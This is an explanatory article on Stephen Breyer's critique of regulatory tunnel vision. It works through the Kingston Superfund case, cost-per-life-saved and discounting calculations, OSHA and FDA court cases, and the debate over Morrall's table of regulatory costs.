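# Regulatory tunnel vision and the cost of removing the last part of a risk

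## What is regulatory tunnel vision?

Regulatory tunnel vision is a fault that critics see in government agencies whose job is to reduce one kind of danger. They say such an agency pursues its goal so far that the last gains cost more than they are worth, while larger dangers, or dangers that would be cheaper to reduce, are neglected because they are the responsibility of another agency or of none. The name comes from Stephen Breyer, an American judge and scholar of administrative law who joined the Supreme Court in 1994. He made this criticism in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a short book based on lectures at Harvard Law School. Judging whether a given agency has the fault involves factual questions about what the last gains cost and whom they protected, as well as a value judgment about what they were worth.

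### The dump in New Hampshire

Breyer's best-known example came from his own court. From the late 1950s until 1981, firms stored and cleaned used chemical drums on a site in Kingston, New Hampshire. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued to make them clean up the site, and by the end only International Minerals & Chemical Corporation (IMC) was still fighting the case. IMC had already spent about $2.6 million on the soil. EPA wanted it cleaner, which would cost another $9.3 million. Flatt's critical review of Breyer's book, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, reprinted his passage on what that money would buy. The extra cleanup would raise the number of days a year on which children could eat small amounts of the dirt without significant harm from 70 to 245. But no children played there, because the site was a swamp, and nobody seemed likely to build on it. Breyer called this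 the problem of "the last 10 percent".

The court record is more complicated than this story. Zubler (1994), in another review called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, wrote that the extra $9.3 million "was spent", but it was the price of what EPA was asking for. Breyer (1990), writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Ottati & Goss, Inc*, upheld the trial judge's refusal to impose EPA's stricter soil standard for PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals that can cause cancer.

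The figures of 70 and 245 days come from a two-page calculation by an EPA expert. She assumed that developers would build houses on the site and that small children would eat a little dirt in the back yard on 245 days a year for three and a half years, about six ounces in all. On those assumptions, soil with 20 parts per million of PCBs would keep the lifetime cancer risk below one in 100,000. The same calculation allowed 70 parts per million if the children ate dirt on only 70 days a year. IMC's cleanup had aimed for 50 parts per million, which by proportion would allow about 98 days, so the book's figure of 70 slightly understates how clean IMC left the soil.

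The correction runs the opposite way for the other group of chemicals, volatile organic compounds (VOCs) such as benzene, which evaporate easily. Breyer's book described a small amount of highly diluted material, but his judicial opinion described worse contamination. It said that 33 of 62 test pits held VOCs above the 10 parts per million that IMC had aimed for, many of them at ten times that level or more. He called the excess "widespread, and in significant amounts" and sent that part of the case back to the trial court for a further remedy.

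The soil eventually got more treatment. According to the New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services' *Ottati & Goss/Great Lakes Container Corporation Site*, the state took over IMC's former part of the land in 2000, and a contractor for the Army Corps of Engineers heated the soil there to drive off the chemicals, finishing in the summer of 2002. EPA's *Five-Year Review Report for Ottati & Goss/Kingston Steel Drum Superfund Site* adds that the state has restricted the land to commercial use, with no day care. In addition to the extra cleanup, the site therefore has a legal restriction meant to keep out the small children who would be most likely to eat the soil.

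These facts make the dump a weaker example than it appears in Breyer's book, but they don't refute his argument, which was about what agencies try to achieve. EPA did try to get the $9.3 million cleanup.

### Who regulates what, and in what units

Congress has divided the work of reducing risk among many agencies. EPA deals with pollution, pesticides and waste sites. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deals with dangers at work, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) with car safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers food and medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers civil nuclear power. Houck (1994), in *Risk Management*, wrote that more than a dozen federal agencies besides EPA and the FDA make decisions about reducing risk.

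Each agency works under its own statutes. In the pure case, a single-hazard agency is responsible for one kind of danger, but not for the costs or dangers its rules create elsewhere. An EPA official who decided to leave the Kingston soil alone could not have given the $9.3 million to the FAA for fireproof aircraft cabins, because the money belonged to IMC, which would have kept it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the first and usually cheaper measures. EPA estimated in its own study of the Kingston site that soil with 7 parts per million of VOCs posed a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. Cleaning the soil to 1 part per million would bring that risk close to one in a million. Spending money on that further cleanup is residual-risk chasing if the same money would reduce more harm elsewhere.

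Cost per life saved is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of early deaths that analysts expect it to prevent. The estimates here assume, in EPA's favor, that a thousand people spend their whole lives on the Kingston soil and that every resulting cancer is fatal. They also attribute the whole $9.3 million to the VOCs and leave out the groundwater, which the trial court dealt with separately. On these assumptions, going from 7 parts per million to 1 would prevent about 0.009 deaths, at roughly $1 billion per life saved. But IMC's own contractor seems to have accepted 87 parts per million as a reasonable average for the soil. From that starting point, the same money would prevent about 0.12 deaths, at around $75 million each. A dispute about soil samples therefore changes the estimate more than tenfold, even before any question of values arises. Both estimates also depend on people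 living at the site, since the cleanup would save no lives if nobody ever did.

Cost per life-year saved is a measure's cost divided by the years of life gained, rather than by the number of deaths prevented. If a $5 million measure saves one person who then lives another 20 years, it costs $250,000 per life-year. If that person lives only five more years, it costs $1 million per life-year, though the cost per life saved is $5 million in both cases.

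To decide whether any of these prices is too high, agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation, the parent of both the FAA and NHTSA, uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure appears in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026. Other agencies set their own. The VSL extends to public decisions the trades that people already make with small risks, such as driving a little faster to arrive on time. It does not measure what a particular person's life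 is worth, and almost nobody would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death.

By this measure, Breyer's conclusion about Kingston still holds after the corrections. Even with a thousand hypothetical residents, the extra cleaning would have cost $75 million per life, about five times today's VSL, before adjusting for inflation since 1990.

Discounting means reducing the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If preventing a death today is valued at $14.2 million, preventing one 20 years from now is valued at about $7.9 million at a 3 percent rate and about $3.7 million at 7 percent. Discounting matters a great deal for cancer, which can appear decades after exposure, but hardly at all for car crashes. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a chemical can reach opposite conclusions about a rule because they chose different rates.

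### Three faults and a circle

Tunnel vision was one of three faults that Breyer found in American risk regulation. The marginal cost of reducing a risk, meaning the cost of the next unit of reduction, is much higher for the last part of the risk than for the first. Breyer argued that an agency with one goal has little reason to stop as this cost climbs.

Breyer called another fault random agenda selection. Publicity and politics largely determine which dangers an agency takes up, and the federal government had no detailed ranking of health and safety risks. He cited a 1990 study by EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, which compared how the public and specialists ranked risks. The public put industrial pollution of waterways near the top and cared little about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, while the specialists ranked the two in the opposite order.

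The remaining fault was inconsistency between programmes. By the figures Breyer used, an FAA rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste disposal cost about $4.2 billion, or 42,000 times as much. He also included rules that create new dangers under this heading. One set of sewage rules would save one life every five years but push towns towards burning the waste, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year. In *Risky Business*, a 1993 review, Noll thought Breyer did a good job of showing that none of the competing methods of deciding what to regulate, economic or otherwise, could plausibly have produced the rules in force.

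Breyer blamed a vicious circle involving the public, Congress and the regulatory agencies, rather than stupid or lazy officials. Ordinary people misjudge small probabilities of terrible outcomes, and he had little hope that better explanation would change this. Members of Congress respond to what alarms their voters, so they write narrow, detailed laws, one crisis at a time. They often do so before anyone knows how large the danger is or what it will cost to reduce. The agencies must then apply those laws where the science is uncertain, extrapolating from animal tests and short studies to a lifetime of human exposure. They also know that judges and other critics will examine every step. According to Noll, an agency in this position would much rather write a rule that is too strict than one that is too lenient. The public sees slow and erratic results, concludes that experts cannot be trusted,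 and presses Congress harder.

To break the circle, Breyer proposed a new civil-service career path that would take officials through several agencies and lead to a small central group. The group would have more authority, staff and scientific skill than the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that already reviewed rules. It would apply one method of assessing risk across all programmes, set priorities among them, and recommend moving money from one to another.

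### The objections

The book came up at Breyer's confirmation hearings in July 1994, where Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist". The committee's record of the hearings, *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to Be an Associate Justice* (1995), includes a paper by the law professor Thomas McGarity, "Could Justice Breyer be Hazardous to Our Health?" Biden still supported the nomination, and he distinguished Breyer's views from those of scholars who would settle every legal question by economics.

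Biden made a more interesting point about values in his opening statement. He said Americans choose to spend a disproportionate amount on saving the lives of people over 80, and large sums on making buildings accessible to disabled people, even though they know that this makes poor economic sense. Flatt used the same point to criticize the book, arguing that much of what Breyer called a problem was policy that reflected other values, and that the public might be right and the experts wrong where a risk is truly uncertain.

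People can reasonably pay more to remove a danger that a company has imposed on its neighbours than one they chose for themselves, and a table of costs per life cannot prove them wrong. A 42,000-fold gap is harder to explain this way. If Breyer's numbers were right, the sewage rules cannot be explained this way at all, since nobody favours causing ten deaths to prevent one.

Zubler accepted Breyer's economics but thought he underestimated the public. He pointed out that workers judge the risks of their own jobs fairly accurately, so a government that wants to protect them should try informing them before it imposes one answer on everybody. This approach works less well for a toxic dump than for a factory, because people near a dump may not know they are exposed. Zubler's main complaint was that Breyer treated the two kinds of risk as the same.

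Flatt also attacked the examples. He wrote that children do eat soil, some of it off unwashed hands and some as mud pies. Southern New Hampshire is fairly densely populated, a swamp may attract children, and a child who likes a spot will play there whenever the weather allows, which in New England is closer to 245 days a year than to 70. He granted that the extra cleaning might still be a bad use of money. His stronger point was that a few striking cases cannot show a fault in the whole structure. He was right, because the Kingston case shows that an agency can ask for too much but not how often agencies do so.

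Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen also objected that it was undemocratic for experts to make decisions about health and safety out of public view, insulated from ordinary political pressure. Breyer answered that "representative democracy is not undemocratic" and that the existing system was less transparent. He argued that a single group of administrators would turn many separate decisions into a smaller number of policy choices and publish the criteria behind them, so Congress and the public could understand what the executive was doing and why.

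This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy. Few members of Congress will read a 40,000-page record like the one in the Kingston case, but members can argue with a published list of priorities. It is a weaker answer to the charge of insulation, because Breyer wanted politicians to see the group's choices more easily but have less influence over them.

Some reviewers who agreed with Breyer's diagnosis doubted that his remedy would work. Noll found the last chapter the least convincing because Breyer had not explained how a few super-bureaucrats could do much to change so large a government, or why anyone who benefited from the existing system would help them. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, questioned whether quantitative risk assessment could ever become scientific enough to earn the trust that the plan required. Breyer was counting on expertise to restore public confidence, though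 by his own account the uncertainty of that expertise had helped destroy that confidence.

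## Why would an agency pay for the last part of a risk?

Breyer observed that the last part of a risk costs the most to remove, and simple arithmetic partly explains why. Suppose a hazard kills 10 people a year, and a filter removes 90 percent of whatever reaches it. The first filter prevents nine deaths a year. A second, identical filter works only on what the first let through, so it prevents 0.9 deaths, and a third prevents 0.09. Even if all three filters cost the same, each life saved by the second would cost ten times as much as one saved by the first, and each life saved by the third would cost a hundred times as much. Later steps often cost more in themselves too, because people tend to do the easy things first.

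In this invented example, the price of each step rises as well:

| Share of the hazard removed | Deaths prevented a year | Added cost a year | Cost per extra life saved | Average cost per life so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | $9 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% | 9.9 | $18 million | $20 million | $2.7 million |
| 99.9% | 9.99 | $45 million | $500 million | $7.2 million |

The whole programme costs $72 million a year and prevents 9.99 deaths, or $7.2 million per life. That is about half of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million VSL, so an agency that looked only at the totals would approve all three steps. The first step costs $9 million and produces $128 million in benefits, the second costs $18 million and produces $13 million, and the third costs $45 million and produces $1.3 million. The full programme has a net benefit of about $70 million a year, compared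 with about $119 million for the first step alone. If the early steps are cheap enough, the average cost per life can stay below the VSL even when the last step costs far more than its benefits.

### Moving money between programmes

A fixed budget saves the most lives when the cost of saving one more life is the same for every hazard. Dividing the money this way doesn't require a VSL.

Suppose one agency has reached the third step in the table, while another can still prevent deaths from a different hazard for $5 million each. Cancelling the third step would free $45 million and lead to 0.09 more deaths a year from the first hazard, or about one every 11 years. The second agency could use that money to prevent nine deaths a year if the cost per death prevented stayed at $5 million. In practice, that cost would rise as the agency used up its cheaper options. Moving money to the second programme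 would reduce total deaths until preventing one more death cost the same in both programmes. At that point, moving money in either direction would increase total deaths.

Suppose two programmes save L₁(x₁) and L₂(x₂) lives when they spend x₁ and x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is fixed, the split that saves the most lives makes the slopes L₁′ and L₂′ equal. The marginal cost of a life is 1/L′, so the marginal costs are then equal too. This assumes that returns diminish steadily, that money can move in small amounts, and that both programmes should get some of it. A programme should get nothing if even the first life it saves would cost more than the last life saved by the other. The result also assumes that every life counts the same, which is a value judgment.

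A uniform standard can easily break the rule. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, because benzene can cause leukemia. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, Justice John Paul Stevens reviewed the costs. Equipment and first-year expenses came to $1,390 for each rubber worker whose exposure would fall, $39,675 for each petrochemical worker, and $82,000 for each worker in the refineries that produce benzene. OSHA had not estimated how much each group would benefit, so these figures can't give a cost per life. But unless a refinery worker stood to gain about 59 times as much as a rubber worker, the same amount of safety cost more in one industry than in the other. Some unions said that certain industries could go well below 1 part per million,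 but OSHA set one limit for everybody, largely because that was easier to administer. Equalizing marginal costs might have meant a stricter limit for some industries and a looser one for others.

### Blame and other people's money

Christopher DeMuth (1980), who then directed a Harvard research project on regulation, suggested in *Constraining Regulatory Costs, Part Two* that regulators go too far because their greatest fear is "a conspicuous disaster" in their own field, such as deformed babies or a major accident. They might therefore demand the removal of 95 percent of a risk when removing 90 percent would cost half as much. In this hypothetical example, the last five percentage points cost as much as the first 90, or 18 times as much per point.

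The argument relies on some harms being easier to blame on officials than others. If a drug that the FDA approved injures children, reporters can find the children and the officials who approved it. If the money spent on the last 5 percent would have saved more people somewhere else, nobody can name those people, and no particular official failed to save them. But blame can also push an agency towards doing too little, because if a rule closes a factory, the closure is conspicuous too, and the owners and workers know whom to complain to.

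An agency also doesn't pay for most of what it requires. Taxes, appropriations and annual budgets limit what it can spend itself, but DeMuth pointed out that nothing similar limits what its rules make other people spend. In *Health and Safety Regulation*, Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994) put OSHA's 1980 budget at $191 million. The benzene rule alone would have required firms to invest about $266 million in equipment, and none of that would have counted against OSHA's budget. An agency does have to publish its reasons, hear objections and defend its rules in court, but DeMuth doubted that these duties restrain it nearly as much as a budget would.

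Some regulated firms may even welcome the last step. DeMuth cited work by Robert Leone of Harvard Business School on rules, such as pollution limits, that force large investments. Under such rules, prices may rise to cover the costs of the firms that find compliance hardest, and firms that can comply cheaply then earn more.

### Laws that limit the weighing of cost

Sometimes Congress has already made the choice for the agency. Viscusi and colleagues observed that none of the laws establishing the main risk agencies required them to balance costs against benefits explicitly, and that many prohibited it.

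The plainest case is the Delaney clause, a provision of federal food law. It forbids the FDA to approve a food or color additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk and whatever the cost of doing without the additive. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes anyway because it considered their risks trivial. The chance of cancer was one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19, according to Cane in *Public Citizen v. Young*. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause has no exception for trivial risks. It reached that conclusion "with some reluctance", according to the opinion on Justia.

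Orange No. 17 is a much better example of the problem than Red No. 19. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the risk from each dye, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01 for the orange dye and about 27 for the red. In *A Review of the Record*, a 1986 survey of federal safety rules, Morrall noted that a ban on Orange No. 17 would save one life in 2,000 years.

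The clause can require a ban even when the evidence of cancer doesn't apply to people. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs, after a petition cited two studies that found cancer in male rats exposed to high levels of the dye. The FDA (2025) explained that the dye causes these cancers through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the agency was acting "as a matter of law". *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, gives the order's deadlines as January 2027 for food and January 2028 for drugs. It is hard to call this tunnel vision on the FDA's part, since the statute required the ban.

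Congress gave OSHA more discretion. For toxic substances, OSHA must set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA took this to mean that if nobody had proved a safe level for a carcinogen, it should choose the lowest limit that industry could meet without ruin. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in the Benzene case. Stevens, writing for a plurality of the justices, held that OSHA must first find that current exposure poses a significant risk, because "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. OSHA could lean towards overprotection where the science was uncertain,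 but it hadn't made the required finding of significant risk.

The ruling left open how dangerous benzene was at 10 parts per million. An industry witness calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. On that estimate, the recurring costs of $34 million a year come to at least $100 million per death prevented, not counting equipment. OSHA rejected the estimate but had none of its own. A Dow Chemical study provided some evidence of a larger danger. It had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and the three men seemed never to have worked with more than 9 parts per million. The researchers thought other chemicals might be responsible.

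Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result, but he wrote that a regulator may lawfully concentrate on one part of a larger problem, even if some people see the outcome as a poor use of resources. He thought correcting that was a job for Congress and the executive.

A year later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the textile industry argued that OSHA must also show a reasonable relationship between a rule's costs and its benefits. The majority disagreed, holding that Congress had already struck that balance by placing workers' health above everything except feasibility. The case concerned cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and former mill workers had the most disabling form. OSHA expected that 13 percent of yarn workers would still have at least a mild form under its new limit, compared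 with 25 percent under the limit the industry proposed. It rejected a union proposal for a stricter limit because the mills lacked the technology to meet it. So a law that rules out balancing costs against benefits can still leave much of a risk in place.

Under these two decisions, OSHA can regulate a toxic substance only if the risk is significant, and it must then go as far as is feasible. It has no duty to stop when saving the next life becomes too expensive. The marginal cost of saving a life may therefore be far higher in a profitable industry than in a struggling one, because the profitable industry can afford to pay more.

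The Clean Air Act goes further for national air-quality standards, which EPA must set at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards. Industry groups argued that a very expensive standard could damage health by closing factories and making people poorer. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this was "unquestionably true", but that Congress had known it and had allowed regulators to consider costs when deciding how and when to meet the standards.

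Breyer, by then a justice, wrote separately. He thought that when a statute is silent or ambiguous, courts should usually let an agency consider costs. But this law's history convinced him that Congress had wanted to force industry to develop new technology. In 1970 opponents had warned that a required 90 percent cut in car emissions could put carmakers out of business, and the catalytic converter then achieved large cuts without doing so. He also wrote that the law does not demand zero risk, and that EPA can leave trivial risks alone and reject a standard that would do more harm to health than good.

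The cost of each step is fixed in the table at the start of this section, but the catalytic converter is evidence that costs can change. If a strict rule leads somebody to invent a cheaper method, a forecast of $500 million per life could be far too high. But an agency can't know in advance that the invention will come, and if it doesn't, people have to pay the forecast price or give up the activity.

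John Graham, who had run OIRA from 2001 to 2006, favored weighing costs and benefits, but in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* he listed several other reasons to want a strict law. A single goal motivates an agency's staff and makes it easy for Congress, the courts and the public to check the agency's work. It also requires little economic information, and it may compensate for the fact that the people a rule protects tend to be poorly organized. Many defenders of such laws don't expect zero risk, because they expect politics to soften the result. Graham answered that regulators often find absolute mandates too impractical to carry out, so the strictest laws may not save many lives.

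### When the last part is worth its price

Sometimes removing the last part of a risk has benefits far beyond the deaths it directly prevents. Eradicating a disease is the best-known example. While smallpox survived anywhere, other countries had to keep guarding against its return. After the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, they could stop routine vaccination. Suppose that controlling some other disease costs $100 million a year, that only a few people still die of it, and that a final campaign to eradicate it would cost $1 billion. Ending the control programme would save $100 million every year from then on, which is worth about $3.3 billion today at a 3 percent discount rate. That is more than the campaign would cost, even without counting the lives saved. An analyst who only divided the $1 billion by the few deaths prevented would leave out these savings, and the campaign would look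 absurdly expensive.

That calculation assumes the campaign succeeds. The global effort to eradicate polio began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, and it was still going in 2025.

Defences against a determined attacker can also have a valuable last step. A burglar who tries every door will find the one that is unlocked, so locking nine doors out of ten achieves very little until the tenth is locked too. Floodwater likewise gets through a levee at its one low section. This reasoning doesn't justify the tenth lock if the burglar can climb through a window, and it doesn't apply to hazards that strike at random. If fires are equally likely to start in any of ten rooms, protecting nine of them prevents about 90 percent of the fires.

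A risk can also look small because it is rare, even when it accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose minor accidents in an industry kill 10 people a year, and each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million. The disaster contributes 100 expected deaths a year, so preventing every minor accident would remove only one-eleventh of the expected total. Halving the chance of the disaster would save 50 lives a year on average, though an agency that spent heavily on doing so might seem obsessed with something that never happens.

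Nobody can directly observe a one-in-10,000 chance, and an official who is free to choose the number can justify almost any expense. Viscusi and colleagues recommended that agencies use the probability-weighted mean of the possible outcomes, which already includes the disaster, rather than the worst case alone. Graham went a little further. He thought that deaths concentrated in one community, as when a dam bursts, may deserve more priority than the same number spread across the country, though he found it hard to say how much more.

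Someone who objects on the basis of rights may accept every number in the table and still think the last step is owed. If a firm has no right to poison its neighbors, it can't excuse itself by showing that the last of the poison is expensive to remove. This argument is persuasive when the harm is large or deliberate, but it is much harder to apply to small risks. Every driver imposes some risk of death on strangers, so an absolute right against risk would forbid driving and almost everything else. Graham, citing the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, argued that even the theories of John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, two philosophers who gave individual rights great weight, don't support an absolute right to protection from risk. A right against significant risks is easier to defend and closely resembles the threshold in the Benzene case, though where to set that threshold is a value judgment.

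### Three signs of residual-risk chasing

If none of these exceptions applies, a steep marginal cost is the first sign that an agency is chasing residual risk. An analyst has to estimate the cost of the last step separately to see this, because the rule's total cost can look reasonable.

The second is that the remaining risk is small, measured in expected deaths among everyone exposed. One person's odds aren't enough to show this, because a one-in-nine-million risk can still mean 27 cancers if a whole country faces it.

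The third sign is that cheaper ways to reduce risk remain unused elsewhere. If there are none, even an expensive step against a small risk may be the best way left to save a life. Morrall made a related point by comparing bee stings, which killed about 40 Americans in 1979, with heart disease, which killed about 733,000. He thought it could make sense to regulate bee stings and leave heart attacks alone if the government could reduce bee stings cheaply and heart attacks only at great cost.

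The benzene rule shows how hard it can be to check for all three. The cost to refineries was high, at $82,000 per worker. The remaining risk was unknown because OSHA hadn't estimated it. The rule also left out more than 795,000 gas station workers, who handled fuel that was up to 2 percent benzene. Protecting them might have reduced risk more cheaply, but the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion gives no figure for the cost.

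## How far apart are regulations in cost per life saved?

Most federal rules, including OSHA's 1978 benzene limit, lack the published data needed to calculate a cost per life saved. By 1986, John Morrall, an economist who reviewed rules at OIRA, had found 44 rules meant to prevent deaths that had reasonably complete estimates of risks, benefits and costs when the agency made its decision. Agencies had issued 26 of them as final rules, were still considering 10, and had rejected 8. Morrall left out the seat belt requirement of the late 1960s and many bans of chemicals that posed tiny risks because he lacked data on them, so the gaps in his sample could bias it in either direction.

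Morrall generally accepted the agencies' cost forecasts, but he thought agencies exaggerate how many lives their rules will save. When an agency gave a range of risk estimates and relied on the highest, he used a middle figure or whichever seemed most reliable. In 12 cases he took an estimate from a published study instead. For ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that OSHA regulated in 1984, he replaced OSHA's estimate, extrapolated from an animal experiment, with an EPA estimate based on human data. For safety rules, he often assumed that a measure would prevent half of the accidents it targeted, while the agency had assumed it would prevent all of them.

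Morrall also gave rules credit for benefits other than lives saved. He subtracted savings such as avoided property damage from the cost, and he counted 50 avoided hospitalizations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one avoided death. Suppose a rule costs $20 million, saves $2 million in property, and prevents five deaths, 100 hospitalizations and four disabilities. Dividing $20 million by five gives $4 million per life. With Morrall's credits, the net cost is $18 million and the rule prevents the equivalent of nine deaths, which gives $2 million per life. Finally, he discounted both costs and lives at 10 percent a year.

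### What Morrall found

These six rows come from his full table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, in 1984 dollars:

| Rule | Agency and year | Status in 1986 | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering columns that collapse in a crash | NHTSA, 1967 | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Benzene leaks from industrial equipment | EPA, 1984 | Final | 0.31 | $2.8 million |
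| Arsenic at work | OSHA, 1978 | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| DES, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed | FDA, 1979 | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Benzene from plants making maleic anhydride | EPA, 1984 | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
| Formaldehyde at work | OSHA, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The full table also lists OSHA's second attempt at a benzene limit, a 1985 proposal that would prevent 3.8 deaths a year at $17.1 million each.

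The median final rule cost about $2 million per life saved, but a few very expensive rules raised the mean to $23 million. The rejected rules had a median of $289 million and a mean of $400 million. The proposals had a median of $10 million and a mean of $9.1 billion, nearly all of which came from two OSHA proposals, on formaldehyde and the pesticide EDB.

Morrall judged which regulations cost too much per life saved by using 16 studies of what people pay to avoid risks. Their estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million, with a mean of $3.3 million. Agencies that used an explicit figure at the time valued a life at about $1 million to $2 million, according to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Morrall concluded that about half of the final rules were worth their cost.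 He was most confident about the ten that cost $19 million or more per life, which he thought very likely wasted resources.

The cheaper rules would prevent most of the deaths. The 26 final rules would prevent 5,381 deaths a year, three-quarters of them through four car-design rules. The ten expensive rules would prevent about 200, or 4 percent.

Across the final and proposed rules, the median cancer rule cost $37.6 million per life saved, about 75 times as much as the median safety rule, at $500,000. (Counting only final rules, the difference is about 54-fold.) At those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules, if more opportunities of the same kind existed. This finding contradicted the advice of several economists who had studied OSHA and wanted it to shift from safety to health, on the grounds that workers can see a dangerous machine more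 easily than a carcinogen. Morrall attributed much of the difference to strict health statutes such as the Delaney clause, since safety laws tend to require only what is "reasonable" or "practicable".

Rules that addressed tiny risks weren't necessarily expensive. A paper in a Senate Judiciary Committee record cited emergency floor lighting on aircraft as an example of how small a regulated risk can be, at about 2.2 deaths a year per 100 million people exposed. By Morrall's figures, the lighting cost only $700,000 per life saved. EPA's proposal on the land disposal of hazardous waste addressed almost the same individual risk at $3.5 billion per life saved.

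Morrall also compared the 11 final rules issued before 1981 with the 15 issued afterwards. In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh benefits against costs where the law allowed. The later rules had fewer extremes, and the mean cost per life saved fell from $30.4 million to $17 million, but the median rose from $1.3 million to $2.8 million.

### The attack on the table

Thirteen of the 44 rules cost more than $100 million per life saved, and agencies had issued only one of them, the ban on DES. People who quoted the table often overlooked this. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education listed benzene storage at $260 million per life, land disposal at over $4.5 billion and formaldehyde at over $92.7 billion as examples of what government regulations cost. These are Morrall's figures raised by about 29 percent, presumably for inflation. In his table, EPA had rejected the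 benzene storage rule, and the other two were only proposals. Breyer's $4.2 billion example, the hazardous waste rule, also seems to be the land disposal proposal in later dollars.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticized Morrall's table in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She compared his estimates with those of the agencies that wrote the rules and found his consistently less favorable. She traced the largest figures to his decisions to lower the agencies' risk estimates and to discount lives saved in the future. She calculated that without these adjustments, nearly every rule she examined cost less than $5 million per life saved.

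In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, Heinzerling's critic John Donohue went through her correction of Morrall's figures in steps. On Morrall's figures, 22 of the 44 rules cost too much. Heinzerling's objections to his estimates, and to his inclusion of rules that agencies had withdrawn or never adopted, reduced the number to 11. Refusing to discount at all reduced it to two. Donohue thought her objections were a real contribution but that refusing to discount was a mistake.

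By Morrall's figures, 22 rules cost too much per life saved, but eight of them had been rejected and four were only proposals. That leaves 10 of the 26 final rules, or 38 percent, which is still a lot. A rejected rule is evidence that an agency declined to spend the money, so it should count in the agency's favor.

### What discounting does to a cancer death

At Morrall's discount rate of 10 percent a year, a death prevented 20 years from now counts as 1/1.1²⁰, or about 0.15, of a death prevented today, and one prevented 30 years from now counts as 0.057. If a year's spending of C prevents N deaths after a delay of L years, the discounted cost per life saved is C(1 + r)ᴸ/N, where r is the discount rate. At 10 percent, a 20-year delay multiplies the cost per life saved by 6.7 and a 30-year delay multiplies it by 17.4.

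OSHA's arsenic rule, for example, cost $92.5 million per life saved. Morrall's article doesn't give the delay he assumed for each rule, so the figures here are calculated with delays of both 20 and 30 years. Each calculation uses the same delay for every final rule that cost more than $5 million per life saved, all of which dealt with cancer.

| Discount rate | Arsenic rule if deaths are 20 years off | Arsenic rule if deaths are 30 years off | Final rules above $5 million per life |
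|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $92.5 million | $92.5 million | 12 |
| 3 percent | $24.8 million | $12.9 million | 10 (20 years) or 6 (30 years) |
| None | $13.7 million | $5.3 million | 6 (20 years) or 3 (30 years) |

With a 30-year delay and a discount rate of zero, nine of the 12 expensive rules no longer count as expensive, even if all of Morrall's risk estimates are unchanged. The median cancer rule also goes from 75 times the cost of the median safety rule to about 11 times with a 20-year delay, or four times with a 30-year one. The true delays surely varied from rule to rule, but any cancer that takes decades to appear will look very expensive to prevent at a 10 percent discount rate.

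### Should a later death count for less?

Morrall argued that anyone who discounts costs must also discount lives. Otherwise, a rule that saves 100 lives ten years from now would rank above an equally expensive rule that saves 99 lives now. A rule that saves a few lives every year forever would also be worth any amount of money today, because its benefits would add up without limit.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, made a related argument in *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*: if lives are discounted at a lower rate than costs, it is always better to wait. Suppose $10 million saves one life today. Invested for a year at 7 percent, it would grow to $10.7 million, enough to save 1.07 lives at the same price. If next year's lives count as much as today's, waiting is better. The same reasoning applies every year after that, so the money is never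 spent.

This is a good argument against discounting money and lives at very different rates, but it assumes that the money will be spent on saving lives later. A factory that doesn't have to buy a filter doesn't put the money into a fund for future workers. The argument also doesn't support a discount rate of 10 percent in particular.

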